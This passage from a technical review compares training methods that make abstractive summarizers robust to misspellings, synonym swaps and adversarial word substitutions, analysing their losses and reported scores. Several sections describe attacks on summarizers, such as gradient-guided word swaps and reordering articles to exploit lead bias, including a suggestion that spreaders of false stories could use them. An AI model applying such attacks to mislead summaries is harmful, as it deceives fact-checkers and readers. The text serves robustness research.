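The loss is zero only if the correct name is more likely than the wrong one by at least the margin $\gamma$. Suppose the margin is 0.05 and the unperturbed probabilities are 0.5 for the correct name, "Alan", and 0.3 for the wrong one, "Galib". The loss is then zero, and the model learns nothing from this example. If the perturbation changes the probabilities to 0.35 and 0.40, the loss becomes 0.18, and the model can learn from the example.

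FRSUM adds this loss, with a weight of 0.3, to the ordinary loss on the unperturbed document. It starts from a model that has almost finished ordinary training and increases the step by 0.1 per epoch (one pass through the training data), up to 0.5.

The team counted how often, at some point while generating a name or number, the model gave a wrong one from the document a higher probability than the correct one. For T5, an encoder-decoder model from Google, FRSUM lowered this rate from 37.3% to 35.7% on XSum and from 37.5% to 36.4% on CNN/DailyMail. With FRSUM but without the perturbation, the rates were 36.2% and 37.2%. So the perturbation accounts for about a third of a small improvement on XSum and most of an even smaller one on CNN/DailyMail. The test used unaltered documents, so it measures confusion between facts rather than resistance to changed words.

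#### Good and bad summaries from perturbed states

Lee and colleagues start from the decoder's output states for the reference summary. They make a bad example, which they call an imposter, by taking one step in the direction that lowers the probability of the reference. They make a good example, a "distant-target", in two steps. The first moves the states so that the summary looks less similar to the document, and the second brings the word predictions back towards the original ones.

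The model learns from these examples through a contrastive loss. It averages the states of each text into a single vector, then trains the document's vector to be similar to those of the reference and the distant-target, and dissimilar to those of the imposter and the summaries of other documents. Those other summaries are usually easy to tell apart, so the model learns little from them. In the loss, an imposter with a cosine similarity of 0.7 to the document counts about 400 times as much as an unrelated summary with a similarity of 0.1.

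Decoder output states convert directly into words, so these perturbed vectors can be read as text. For an XSum reference about an ancient board game found in a Chinese tomb, the distant-target changed only "found" to "discovered". The imposter began "America's gained vast Africa most well geographical countries". Such nonsense does not resemble the more common error in practice, a fluent summary with one wrong fact.

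The imposters also cast doubt on AdvGrad's assumption that a small perturbation preserves the meaning. Wu and colleagues train the model to ignore such perturbations, whereas Lee and colleagues treat them as destroying the meaning and train the model to notice them. Both assumptions could be right in their own setting, since the two methods perturb different layers by different amounts. But the size of a perturbation alone does not show whether it preserves the meaning. This may also help explain why AdvGrad did so badly at the decoder's output, where a perturbation can change the words themselves.

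#### AdvSumm

AdvSumm perturbs the encoder output $h$ with one signed-gradient step:

$$h' = h + \epsilon \cdot \mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_h \mathcal{L}\big).$$

The sign function keeps only whether each number in the gradient is positive or negative. If the gradient is (3, −0.001) and $\epsilon$ is 0.01, the change is (0.01, −0.01), even though changing the second number hardly affects the loss. Because every number changes by the full $\epsilon$, the total change is large. For BART and an average XSum article, the change has a Euclidean length of about 6.6, which is 33 times AdvGrad's radius, though the two methods perturb different layers.

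The paper's algorithm differs from this formula. It multiplies the gradient by a step size and takes the minimum of the result and $\epsilon$, which caps large positive changes but not large negative ones. In both versions, training proceeds as follows:

```
h = encoder(x)
loss = -log P(y | h)        (used only to find the perturbation)
h_adv = h + perturbation
loss = -log P(y | h_adv)    (replaces the first loss)
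update encoder and decoder to reduce loss
```

The second loss overwrites the first before the weights change, so the update depends only on the perturbed version. Lee and colleagues' method, AdvGrad and FRSUM all keep an ordinary loss on the unperturbed document, which helps preserve performance on clean text. AdvSumm never trains the decoder on the exact encoder output it receives at test time, which may be one reason its clean ROUGE scores fell.

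## Penalties for different outputs on original and altered inputs

Most of the methods so far train a summarizer to reproduce the reference summary from an altered input. A consistency loss instead penalizes differences between the model's predictions on the original and altered inputs. AdvSeq and DASum both use one, and in AdvSeq it seems to account for nearly all the benefit of the embedding perturbations.

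### Kullback-Leibler divergence

The usual measure of the difference is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence. If the model gives word $v$ the probability $P(v)$ for the original document and $Q(v)$ for the altered one, the divergence is

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P\,\|\,Q) = \sum_v P(v)\,\log\frac{P(v)}{Q(v)} .$$

The penalty is zero when the two predictions are identical and positive otherwise. For example, BART wrote "gop" instead of "his" when describing the policies Obama wanted voters to back. This illustration uses invented probabilities and assumes that these are the only two possible words.

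| Next word | Original document, P | Attacked document, Q |
|---|---|---|
| his | 0.99 | 0.50 |
| gop | 0.01 | 0.50 |

Then $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P\,\|\,Q)$ is 0.99 × log(0.99/0.50) + 0.01 × log(0.01/0.50) = 0.68 − 0.04 = 0.64. Swapping the two distributions gives 0.50 × log(0.50/0.99) + 0.50 × log(0.50/0.01) = −0.34 + 1.96 = 1.61. The second number is larger because one word has a probability of 0.50 in the attacked prediction but only 0.01 in the original. The symmetric version, $\mathrm{KL}_S$, is the sum of the two, 2.25.

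### The model's own prediction as the target

The loss on the reference summary depends only on the probability of the reference word. Suppose that word is "his" and the model gives it a probability of 0.5 for both the original and the altered document, but the attack lowers the probability of "the" from 0.4 to 0.1 and raises that of "gop" from 0.1 to 0.4. The reference loss is 0.69 for both documents, but a consistency loss penalizes the change because the KL divergence between the two distributions is 0.42.

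The clean prediction is also a more forgiving target than the reference summary, because it usually gives some probability to other acceptable words, while the reference contains only one. But a consistency loss can't correct a bad prediction. If the model gives the reference word a probability of 0.1 for both documents, the consistency loss may be zero, while the reference loss is 2.30. The methods therefore keep the ordinary loss on the original document.

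Training can also reduce the difference by changing the clean prediction. In the example, the model could lower the probability of "his" for the original document. The AdvSeq and DASum losses, as printed, don't prevent this, and only the ordinary loss discourages it. A consistency loss also doesn't help when the attack changes the meaning, as with "wildfire" and "bonfire".

### Random noise in R3F and adversarial noise in SMART

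Aghajanyan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2020), in *Better Fine-Tuning by Reducing Representational Collapse*, wanted to preserve what a model learns in pre-training, which ordinary fine-tuning partly destroys. Their method, R3F, adds random noise $z$ to the embeddings and minimizes

$$-\log P(y \mid x;\theta) + \lambda\,\mathrm{KL}_S\big(P(\cdot \mid e(x)),\; P(\cdot \mid e(x)+z)\big).$$

R3F needs one more forward pass than ordinary training and no extra backward pass. If a backward pass takes as much computation as two forward passes, each R3F training step takes the equivalent of four forward passes instead of three. Methods that search for harmful noise, such as FreeLB, take at least six.

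On clean documents, R3F raised BART's ROUGE-1 from 39.29 to 40.45 on Gigaword, from 44.16 to 44.38 on CNN/DailyMail, and from 24.19 to 30.31 on Reddit TIFU. The CNN/DailyMail gain is small enough to be noise. The CNN/DailyMail baseline is also identical to the score Lewis and colleagues published for BART, so differences in set-up may have contributed to the gain.

R3F's noise is so small that it can hardly prepare a summarizer for changed words. Its scale is 0.00001 for each number in an embedding, a thousandth of the range AdvGrad uses for its starting noise. For small changes, KL divergence grows roughly with the square of the change, so the penalty should be about a million times smaller than with AdvGrad's starting noise. R3F then multiplies the penalty by a weight $\lambda$ of at most 0.1 for summarization.

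Dropout may explain why R3F has any effect. Aghajanyan and colleagues trained with 10% dropout. If the two forward passes switched off different parts of the network, the difference between them would have changed the predictions far more than the noise did. R3F would then mainly train the model to make the same prediction whichever parts are off.

Jiang, He and colleagues (2019), in *SMART*, had earlier used a gradient to look for the most disruptive noise. Their penalty is

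$$\max_{\|\tilde{x}-e(x)\|_\infty \le \epsilon}\; \mathrm{KL}_S\big(P(\cdot \mid \tilde{x}),\; P(\cdot \mid e(x))\big),$$

where the limit $\epsilon$ applies to each number separately and is again 0.00001. SMART starts from random noise and takes one gradient step. The step can change a number by up to 0.001, a hundred times the limit, before SMART cuts it back. The gradient therefore determines the final perturbation wherever it isn't very small, whereas AdvGrad's published settings leave its perturbation mostly random.

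SMART has a second penalty, which compares the model's predictions with those it would make with a running average of its earlier weights. This keeps any one update from changing the model too much. The benefits of the two penalties overlap considerably. On RTE, a textual entailment task with only 2,500 training examples, SMART raised BERT's accuracy from 63.5% to 71.2%. Accuracy was 70.8% without the noise penalty and 71.2% without the penalty on updates. On MNLI, a similar task with 393,000 examples, SMART raised accuracy from 84.5% to 85.6%, and removing the noise penalty cut it to 84.8%.

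The much larger gain on the small dataset suggests that SMART mostly prevents overfitting. Jiang and colleagues also found that accuracy on a set of adversarial entailment examples rose from 51.9% to 56.9%. However, they tested only language-understanding tasks and no summarizers.

### AdvSeq without its consistency loss

AdvSeq applies the symmetric penalty to every altered version of an example. For embeddings perturbed along the gradient, Wu and colleagues use

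$$\sum_t \mathrm{KL}_S\big(P(y_t \mid x', y'_{<t}),\; P(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})\big),$$

where $x'$ is the perturbed document and $y'_{<t}$ the perturbed decoder input. The term for documents with swapped words leaves the decoder input unchanged.

They also tested AdvGrad without the penalty, on clean XSum articles.

| Training | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-2 | ROUGE-L | FactCC | QuestEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
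| AdvGrad | 46.13 | 22.72 | 37.81 | 23.49 | 47.82 |
| AdvGrad without KL | 45.25 | 21.98 | 36.89 | 23.13 | 45.90 |
| Ordinary BART | 45.20 | 21.90 | 36.88 | 23.64 | 45.89 |

Removing the penalty eliminates 0.88 of AdvGrad's 0.93-point gain in ROUGE-1 and nearly all of its gain in QuestEval. It makes little difference to FactCC, on which AdvGrad scores slightly lower than ordinary BART.

All five scores in the middle row are identical to those Wu and colleagues report for FreeLB in their main comparison, so the model without KL seems to be FreeLB. FreeLB also perturbs embeddings, but it trains the model to produce the reference summary from them. If so, the experiment compares two targets for the perturbed inputs, and the model's own prediction on the clean input works better than the reference summary.

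Some of AdvGrad's advantage over R3F may come from its larger noise, since so little of its perturbation follows the gradient. R3F, which uses much smaller random noise, scored 45.47 in ROUGE-1. The methods may differ in other ways, such as whether they perturb the decoder input, but that difference alone would not explain the gap, because AdvGrad scored 45.81 without decoder perturbations.

The ablation covers only clean articles. It is good evidence that a consistency loss can improve ordinary summaries, but it does not show how much of AdvSeq's resistance to attacks comes from this loss.

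### DASum's one-directional penalty

DASum compares the clean prediction with two others, one made with altered decoder inputs $\hat{y}$ and one made from the attacked document $\hat{x}$:

$$\mathcal{L}_c = D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(P(y \mid x)\,\|\,P(y \mid x,\hat{y})\big) + D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(P(y \mid x)\,\|\,P(y \mid \hat{x})\big).$$

Chen and colleagues call this divergence "bidirectional", but the formula has only one direction for each pair. In the "gop" example, the formula would give a penalty of 0.64, compared with 2.25 for the symmetric version. The missing direction gives the heavier penalty to new words that the clean prediction nearly rules out, such as the erroneous "gop". If the code matches the formula, adding this direction might make DASum more robust.

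On attacked Gigaword sentences, removing $\mathcal{L}_c$ lowered ROUGE-1 from 38.15 to 37.21, ROUGE-L from 35.31 to 34.32 and QuestEval from 28.17 to 25.87. The drop in ROUGE-1 is about a third of DASum's lead over ordinary BART. This ablation is easier to interpret than those of the other two losses because it removes only the comparison between predictions, and the model still trains on attacked documents and altered decoder inputs.

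The drops in ROUGE-1 from removing each of the three losses in turn add up to 3.17 points, which is more than DASum's lead of 2.92. Some of that lead may also come from the added spelling errors. The losses therefore seem to reinforce one another, unless the excess is due to chance.

Whether the benefit carries over to other alterations is a separate question, and newer research on language models gives some reason for doubt.

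### Consistency between different prompts

Prompt Perturbation Consistency Learning (PPCL), introduced in 2024, applies a similar penalty to large language models. According to *Flip-Flop Consistency* (2025), it trains a model on both a clean request and a version with synonyms, a paraphrase or similar-sounding words. Its penalty uses the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026) defines as

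$$\mathrm{JS}(P\,\|\,Q) = \tfrac12 D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P\,\|\,M) + \tfrac12 D_{\mathrm{KL}}(Q\,\|\,M), \qquad M = \tfrac12(P+Q).$$

This version is symmetric and never exceeds log 2 (about 0.69), so a single badly wrong word can't dominate the loss. In the "gop" example it is 0.19.

PPCL first averages the predictions over all the answer's tokens, which discards their order. Suppose a model correctly predicts "police killed the gunman" from a clean document but "gunman killed the police" from an altered one, with the same confidence in each word. The averages are identical, so the penalty is zero. Comparing the predictions at each position is safer for summaries, where it matters who did what.

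Sadrieh and Štefánik (2026), in *Prompt-Robust Language Models*, compared PPCL with the simpler method of training on many wordings of each prompt. They fine-tuned four models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters on 48 datasets, then tested them on 11 datasets from other tasks. The simpler method mostly matched or beat PPCL. One of the best approaches used a single wording within each batch and changed it between batches. The smaller Llama model trained this way had an average ROUGE-L score of 0.363 on the worst wording, compared with 0.210 after ordinary fine-tuning on one wording.

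PPCL lowered the divergence between prompts for both Llama models on held-out examples from the training tasks, but this advantage disappeared on the new tasks. Varied prompts alone had already cut the divergence to between a half and a fifth, so there was little left for the penalty to reduce. Sadrieh and Štefánik mostly tested short answers and changes to instructions, not long documents with altered words. Still, their results suggest comparing any consistency loss with plain training on the same altered inputs, as DASum's ablation does, and then testing both models on alterations that neither was trained on.

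### Segments and adapters in S²R²

A penalty that sums or averages over a whole summary can be small even when one crucial name is wrong. S²R², a method from May 2026, therefore divides each summary into segments and gives extra weight to the segment that changes most.

S²R² trains a model through LoRA adapters. LoRA keeps each pre-trained weight matrix $W_0$ fixed and adds to it the product of two much smaller matrices, $BA^\top$. Training only $A$ and $B$ takes far less memory than training all the weights.

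The model first summarizes the original and altered documents. S²R² splits both summaries at punctuation marks and represents each segment as a vector. The distance between two segments is one minus their cosine similarity. Optimal transport then finds the matching between the two sets with the smallest total distance. It can divide one segment's weight among several others, so moving or splitting a sentence adds little to that total if the content stays the same.

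Each clean segment $u$ gets a drift $d_u$, the cost of its share of the matching. For $U$ segments, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{sem}} = \frac1U\sum_{u=1}^{U} d_u + \frac1\beta\log\sum_{u=1}^{U} e^{\beta d_u}.$$

The first term is the average drift, and the second is close to the largest drift when $\beta$ is large. The loss is therefore higher when drift is concentrated in one segment than when the same total is spread evenly. For example, with $\beta$ set to 10, three segments with drifts of 0.2 each have a loss of 0.20 + 0.31 = 0.51. Drifts of 0.1, 0.1 and 0.4 have the same average, but their loss is 0.20 + 0.41 = 0.61.

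S²R² also limits the growth of the adapters by penalizing the product of the sizes of $A$ and $B$ in the attention layers. If an alteration changes a layer's input from $H$ to $H+\varepsilon$, the layer computes

$$(H+\varepsilon)(W_0+BA^\top) = HW_0 + HBA^\top + \varepsilon W_0 + \varepsilon BA^\top .$$

A large adapter can amplify the alteration through the last term. The penalty doesn't affect $\varepsilon W_0$, the part of the alteration that passes through the fixed weights. It also limits $HBA^\top$, through which the adapter learns to summarize, so too strong a penalty could leave the model poorly trained for its task.

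### Results with typos, synonyms and paraphrases

The S²R² paper compares its method with R3F and SMART, using LoRA adapters to train BART-base, T5-base and Mistral-7B with each. PubMed is a collection of biomedical articles. The typo test also deleted some words.

The table gives the size of the relative change in ROUGE-L when the documents were altered. The last column is one minus the BERTScore between a model's summaries of the clean and altered documents, averaged over the three tests, so a lower number means the summaries were more similar.

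| Model and dataset | Method | Typos | Synonyms | Paraphrases | Difference between summaries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BART-base, CNN/DailyMail | R3F | 9.5% | 6.1% | 8.7% | 0.62 |
| | SMART | 0.1% | 0.1% | 1.8% | 0.18 |
| | S²R² | 0.1% | 0.2% | 0.6% | 0.20 |
| BART-base, XSum | R3F | 3.2% | 1.9% | 5.5% | 0.43 |
| | SMART | 1.1% | 0.0% | 2.6% | 0.22 |
| | S²R² | 3.5% | 1.4% | 0.7% | 0.21 |
| T5-base, PubMed | R3F | 12.7% | 3.3% | 10.4% | 0.57 |
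| | SMART | 5.1% | 0.6% | 5.2% | 0.61 |
| | S²R² | 32.3% | 15.9% | Not given | 0.18 |
| Mistral-7B, PubMed | R3F | 8.9% | 5.7% | 24.2% | 0.52 |
| | SMART | 8.9% | 5.9% | 22.2% | 0.49 |
| | S²R² | 8.0% | 5.5% | 9.0% | 0.55 |

S²R² does best on paraphrases wherever the paper gives a figure, most clearly with Mistral-7B. This fits its design, which compares the content of segments instead of individual words. On typos and synonyms, SMART does better with BART-base on XSum and far better with T5-base. SMART also keeps Mistral's summaries closer in meaning.

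Some of the paper's totals make S²R² look better than these results do. For BART-base on CNN/DailyMail, the paper reports an average change of 0.12%, which is 81% less than SMART's. The three changes for S²R² average 0.26%, or 60% less than SMART's. The lower figure comes from subtracting the first two changes from the third, so gains in ROUGE-L apparently canceled out losses in the paper's average.

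The paper also combines its measures into one score, weighting the difference in meaning at 80% and the ROUGE-L change and the share of edited words at 10% each. For Mistral-7B, it reports the same score, 0.442, for SMART and S²R², but applying the formula to the paper's figures gives 0.495 for S²R², which is worse than both SMART and R3F (0.467).

S²R² also did better than SMART and R3F when the team trained BART-base on one dataset and tested it on another. With training on CNN/DailyMail and testing on PubMed, the average size of the ROUGE-L change was 2.3% for S²R², 5.2% for SMART and 8.7% for R3F. With training on XSum and testing on CNN/DailyMail, it was 0.5%, 1.3% and 14.8%, respectively. The S²R² summaries also stayed more alike in meaning in both cases. These tests changed the dataset but used the same three kinds of alteration.

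The team left separate tests of the segment loss and the adapter limit for future work, so it is unclear which produced these results. The limit clearly kept the adapters smaller, since with Mistral-7B the paper's measure of their size was 58 for S²R² and 462 for SMART. Smaller adapters are only an advantage if the model still summarizes well.

### Relative change and the missing clean scores

The main measure is the proportional drop in ROUGE-L, which, like any drop, ignores how good the clean summaries are. A model that scores 20 on both clean and altered documents gets a perfect 0, while one that scores 40 on clean documents and 38 on altered ones gets 0.05. The two other measures, difference in meaning and share of edited words, also compare a model's summaries only with each other.

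The paper describes S²R²'s clean performance as "competitive", but its result tables give no absolute ROUGE scores on clean documents. They also have no row for ordinary LoRA fine-tuning, so they can't show whether any of the three methods made summaries of clean documents better or worse.

The T5-base results suggest that this omission could be serious. The paper reports a combined score of 0.2355 for S²R² on T5-base but not its ROUGE-L change on paraphrases. The combined score implies an average ROUGE-L change of about 81%. With changes of 32% on typos and 16% on synonyms, the change on paraphrases would have to be at least 196%. A score can't fall by more than 100%, so ROUGE-L would have had to rise to at least about three times its clean level, which is plausible only if the clean score was very low. The combined score could itself be a mistake, as it seems to be for Mistral-7B, but the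 absolute clean scores would be enough to tell.

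## Scores on noisy and attacked documents

DASum and AdvSeq both beat ordinary fine-tuning on attacked documents. But neither paper clearly describes an attack built against the defended model, and DASum's test documents came from the same attack as its training documents.

### DASum on attacked news

Chen and colleagues compared DASum with ordinary BART, R3F, SSTIA and ProphetNet, a model pre-trained to predict several upcoming words at once. They attacked the test documents with SummAttacker, using the same budgets as in training.

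| Dataset | Model | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-2 | ROUGE-L | BERTScore | QuestEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gigaword | BART | 35.23 | 15.64 | 32.52 | 87.33 | 22.37 |
| | ProphetNet | 35.56 | 15.87 | 32.79 | 88.45 | 23.62 |
| | R3F | 35.69 | 16.29 | 32.91 | 88.60 | 23.42 |
| | SSTIA | 36.55 | 16.90 | 33.25 | 88.72 | 23.76 |
| | DASum | 38.15 | 18.53 | 35.31 | 88.90 | 28.17 |
| CNN/DailyMail | BART | 36.45 | 12.29 | 33.36 | 87.23 | 19.76 |
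| | ProphetNet | 36.98 | 12.68 | 33.80 | 87.33 | 19.85 |
| | R3F | 37.28 | 12.98 | 34.83 | 87.59 | 20.01 |
| | SSTIA | 37.49 | 13.05 | 35.15 | 87.69 | 20.21 |
| | DASum | 42.17 | 18.06 | 39.08 | 88.90 | 27.14 |

DASum has the highest score in every column. In ROUGE-1, it leads SSTIA, the next best model, by 1.60 points on Gigaword and 4.68 on CNN/DailyMail. The other four models are close together on CNN/DailyMail, and all score below the 40.42 that copying the first three sentences earns on unaltered articles. (Copying from the attacked articles would also score lower, because some of the copied words would have changed.)

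These leads amount to only a few words. If a headline and its reference both have eight words, one more matching word adds 12.5 points to that headline's ROUGE-1. DASum's lead of 2.92 points over BART on Gigaword therefore equals about one extra matching word in every four headlines. On CNN/DailyMail, where references average 56 tokens, its lead of 5.72 points equals about three words per summary.

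SummAttacker changes one word in a Gigaword sentence and about 35 in a CNN/DailyMail article. DASum's whole ROUGE-1 lead could therefore come from restoring some of the original words, as when it wrote "wildfire" for "bonfire". Restoring words is useful if the replacements are true synonyms, but it is a narrower skill than resisting misleading text in general.

QuestEval offers a partial check because it compares the summary with the source document. On this metric, SSTIA beats BART by only 1.39 points on Gigaword and 0.45 on CNN/DailyMail, while DASum beats BART by 5.80 and 7.38. But Chen and colleagues do not specify whether they used the original or the attacked document as the source. DASum's gain would be much stronger evidence if they used the attacked document, because restoring a word would then lower its score, whereas with the original it would again raise the score.

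Chen and colleagues also compare scores on attacked documents with scores on clean ones. SSTIA's ROUGE-1 dropped by 4.01 points on Gigaword, and the average of R3F's three ROUGE scores dropped by 7.33 on CNN/DailyMail. DASum had the smallest percentage drop on every measure. On Gigaword, its ROUGE-2 fell by 2.22 points and its BERTScore by 0.28.

They conclude that summarizers of short documents are more vulnerable, perhaps because a long article offers other places to find the same information. The competing models lose more on CNN/DailyMail articles (about seven points) than on Gigaword sentences (about four), but the attack changes some 35 words in an article and only one in a sentence. The conclusion is therefore more plausible for the damage per changed word.

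### Rising noise and a stronger attack

For the noise test, Chen and colleagues replaced increasing percentages of the words in Gigaword with misspellings. They give the results for BART, SSTIA and DASum only as curves. All four measures fell sharply for BART and SSTIA, and least for DASum.

Their examples show the kinds of errors that can accompany falling scores. When "conference" was misspelled as "confecence" in the sentence about European and Mediterranean ministers, BART's summary omitted the conference and placed the meeting in Greece, which the sentence does not mention. In the story about the Zambian stadium, SSTIA's summary of the clean text correctly gave overcrowding as the cause of the deaths. Its summary of the misspelled text left out the cause and reported that fans had been injured, not killed. DASum produced the same correct summary for both versions.

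Of the three models, only DASum seems to have been trained on spelling errors. Chen and colleagues do not specify whether those errors came from the same table as the test errors. If they did, DASum may have learned many of the exact misspellings in the test, because the tables list only a few for each word. Belinkov and Bisk acknowledge that the same replacements appear in the training and test texts of their own experiments. A fairer test would include misspellings withheld from training.

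Chen and colleagues also varied K, the number of candidate words in SummAttacker, from 2 to 14. DASum's ROUGE-L is 35.31 with ten candidates, and the scale on their graph ends at about 35.5, so reducing K to two can have raised the score by only a fraction of a point. DASum is therefore fairly insensitive to K, but varying K only changes the strength of the same attack.

### AdvSeq's robustness test

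AdvSeq's test used a less familiar attack, the slower word-by-word search instead of AdvSwap. However, both attacks replace words with nearby ones in the embedding space.

Wu and colleagues compared four systems on attacked documents and report that AdvSeq's scores fell the least and were the best on almost every measure, though they show the values only in a graph. In a separate dialogue test, the models ranked possible replies. BART ranked a consistent reply first 37.64% of the time without the attack and 35.62% with it. The attack did not lower AdvSeq's rate.

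A summary can be stable under attack and still contain an unsupported claim. For the article about the Hangzhou internet court, BART's summary moved the court to South Korea after the attack, while AdvSeq's kept it in China. But both before and after the attack, AdvSeq's summary contained the claim that China was the first country in the world to open such a court. The quoted parts of the article don't support this, and they mention that online portals for legal disputes already exist elsewhere.

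AdvSeq did worse in an example where the task was to write a biography from a table of facts. The attack had changed the man's occupation from "Diplomat" to "Albright". AdvSeq called him an "entomologist and Albright", changed his birth month from June to "Jane" and invented a birthplace in Rio de Janeiro. BART invented the same birthplace. (Both models had already made up a different one, Paris, when they worked from the unaltered table.)

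### Attacks made for one model and tested on another

How to interpret the results depends on which model the attacks targeted. Chen and colleagues write that SummAttacker finds vulnerable words "for the target model", which suggests a separate attack on each summarizer. But they use BART as the model inside SummAttacker and refer to a single attacked test set, and in their examples SSTIA and DASum receive the same substitutions. They don't specify whether they attacked each summarizer separately, but a single set of documents made with BART's gradients seems more likely.

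Wu and colleagues are no clearer. Their examples also give BART and AdvSeq the same altered text, so they probably ran the search against BART and then tested the other models on the resulting text.

If so, both tests favour every model except BART. Suppose ten one-word substitutions in a sentence cause an error in BART and ten cause an error in a second model, but only two affect both models. If the attack always picks one of BART's ten at random, BART fails every time and the second model fails one time in five. The second model looks far more robust, although the same number of substitutions cause it to fail.

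Testing a second copy of ordinary BART, fine-tuned with a different random seed, would measure this effect. If the copy also did much better than the original BART on the attacked documents, part of DASum's or AdvSeq's advantage would come from the choice of target. Neither paper reports such a test. ProphetNet's scores give a rough hint for SummAttacker. ProphetNet, a different network, scored only 0.33 ROUGE-1 points above BART on attacked Gigaword sentences. If the two are about equally good on clean text, the attack isn't very specific to BART.

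An attacker who adapts to the defended model is a harder test. In the example, such an attacker would search the second model directly, find one of its own ten weaknesses and succeed every time. For DASum, this would mean rerunning SummAttacker with DASum's attention weights and gradients. A thorough test would also include a search that generates new summaries, like the one Wu and colleagues used, because adversarial training can make a model's gradients less useful to an attacker without removing its weaknesses. A search that doesn't use gradients could still find them.

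A shared test set is reasonable for accidental errors, or for an attacker who writes one text to mislead many systems. But even if few real attackers have access to a summarizer's weights, an attacker who can submit documents and read the output can adapt without them.

Results for classifiers suggest that some of the benefit would remain under a direct attack. When Ivgi and Berant attacked each of their film-review classifiers directly, training on fixed attacks still helped, though much less than training on regenerated ones. DASum seems to use fixed attacks, so its advantage might shrink considerably under such a test.

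### Spelling errors unlike those in training

Belinkov and Bisk tested whether training on one kind of spelling error protects against another. They trained separate German-to-English translation models on text with scrambled letters, keyboard slips or natural errors, and one model on a mixture of all three. The table shows BLEU scores.

| Training text | Test: scrambled letters | Test: keyboard slips | Test: natural errors |
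|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 1.02 | 6.40 | 14.02 |
| Scrambled letters | 33.56 | 3.00 | 14.47 |
| Keyboard slips | 1.16 | 33.28 | 13.88 |
| Natural errors | 0.93 | 4.80 | 34.59 |
| All three | 30.04 | 29.81 | 31.60 |

Each model did well on the errors it had trained on, but on the others it did almost as badly as the clean-trained model, or worse. Training on one kind of error did help with closely related kinds, but mainly when the training errors were the harder ones. The model trained on fully scrambled words scored 33.44 on words with two letters swapped, while a model trained on swaps scored 2.19 on fully scrambled words. The model trained on the mixture had the best average, but it had seen all three kinds of error in training.

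Belinkov and Bisk looked at about 40 natural German errors to find out why training on artificial errors was such poor preparation for natural ones. About a third of the natural errors reflected how words sound, and another third were missing letters. None of the artificial errors imitated either kind.

Karpukhin, Levy and colleagues (2019), in *Training on Synthetic Noise Improves Robustness to Natural Noise in Machine Translation*, had more success by also training on deletions and insertions. They left 60% of training words unchanged and gave each word a 10% chance each of having a letter deleted, a letter inserted, a letter replaced or two letters swapped. They used natural errors only for testing.

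| Source language | Share of test words with errors | BLEU after clean training | BLEU after training with artificial errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| German | 2.4% | 32.73 | 32.95 |
| German | 9.7% | 27.93 | 31.32 |
| German | 39.4% | 12.49 | 23.34 |
| French | 53.7% | 11.48 | 19.43 |
| Czech | 24.5% | 16.64 | 18.91 |

When the text had the most errors, this training recovered half of the lost BLEU points for German, 28% for French and 21% for Czech. It made almost no difference when only 2.4% of the German words had errors, which is closer to ordinary writing.

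Deletions mattered most. Removing them from training lowered the German score at the highest error rate from 23.34 to 14.96, while removing swaps lowered it only to 23.07. This fits Belinkov and Bisk's finding that missing letters are common in natural errors. Training on artificial errors can therefore help with unfamiliar natural ones if both damage words in similar ways.

The benefit did not extend to Reddit posts, where the score rose by 0.5 points for French to English and fell by 0.5 for English to French. Karpukhin and colleagues suggest that misspellings are a small part of the difficulty, compared with slang, new names and unusual grammar. DASum's results on misspelled news sentences are likewise weak evidence of how well it would summarize informal writing.

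### Rewritten sentences and changes of position

Chen and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only changes to words, and that robustness also includes resistance to changes in sentences or whole documents. Paraphrasing changes grammar as well as vocabulary. *Where Do Prompt Perturbations Break Generation?* (2026), which introduced S²R², calls paraphrasing more challenging than synonym replacement, and most of its results are consistent with this.

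Large language models may show the opposite pattern. *Brittlebench* (2026) tested how changes to prompts affect these models. Paraphrases by a language model did comparatively little harm and sometimes improved the scores of open-weight models. Word-level changes lowered scores more, including those of Claude Opus 4.5, a commercial model then among the strongest. This may be because language models tend to paraphrase in common wording, while word-level changes introduce unusual words or spellings. The study used general benchmarks rather than summaries, so the results are not directly comparable.

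A summarizer can also fail because of where a sentence appears. News stories usually begin with the main facts, so summarizers learn to rely heavily on opening sentences, which is known as lead bias. *Attacks against Abstractive Text Summarization Models through Lead Bias and Influence Functions* tested how easily an attacker could exploit this bias. The models summarized groups of related news articles, and the attacks changed or moved the opening of the first article without needing access to the models' weights. The study suggests that someone spreading false stories might use such an attack to keep a claim out of the summaries that fact-checkers read.

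The table gives the percentage of cases in which the opening sentences still appeared in the summary, for BART and three chatbots of 2024.

| Change | BART | GPT-3.5 | Claude Sonnet | Gemini 1.0 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.4 | 92.7 | 91.5 | 94.9 |
| Deleted letters | 17.4 | 92.1 | 91.5 | 92.9 |
| Synonyms | 36.2 | 87.3 | 90.2 | 89.3 |
| Words in look-alike characters | 16.3 | 36.6 | 64.7 | 32.9 |
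| First article moved to the end | 10.9 | 21.7 | 19.0 | 11.9 |

The chatbots handled synonyms and missing letters well, the kinds of change that DASum trains on, but moving the first article affected them almost as much as it affected BART. Synonyms were the mildest of the eleven attacks for BART, T5 and Pegasus, another pre-trained summarizer. BART's ROUGE-1 fell from 32.5 to 27.4 with synonyms, to 17.2 with deleted letters and to 19.0 when the first article was moved. The order was similar on a collection of scientific texts, where synonyms again lowered ROUGE-1 the least for all three models.

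Leaving out the opening sentence is not always an error. If an editor moves an article to the end of a group, a summarizer may reasonably treat it as less important. The fall in ROUGE-1 is better evidence of harm, because the reference summaries stayed the same.

The study did not test DASum, AdvSeq or any other defence. Training on synonyms seems unlikely to help much against reordering, because the altered training documents keep their sentences in the original order. The consistency losses in DASum and AdvSeq don't compare different sentence orders either.

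*Demoting the Lead Bias in News Summarization via Alternating Adversarial Learning* (2021) addresses the reliance on position directly. "Adversarial" here refers to two networks with opposing aims. First, a small network learns to predict each sentence's position from the encoder's hidden states. The summarizer then trains on its normal task while pushing these predictions as close as possible to an even spread, such as 10% for each of ten positions. A weight balances the summarizer's two goals, which matters because position is a useful clue in news.

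### False names and numbers in FRSUM

FRSUM's test does not alter the document, so its results are not comparable with DASum's or AdvSeq's. The table extends the T5 results given earlier to the other models that Wu and colleagues trained. It shows the attack's success rate, which is how often the model ranked a false name or number from the document above the correct one, so lower is better.

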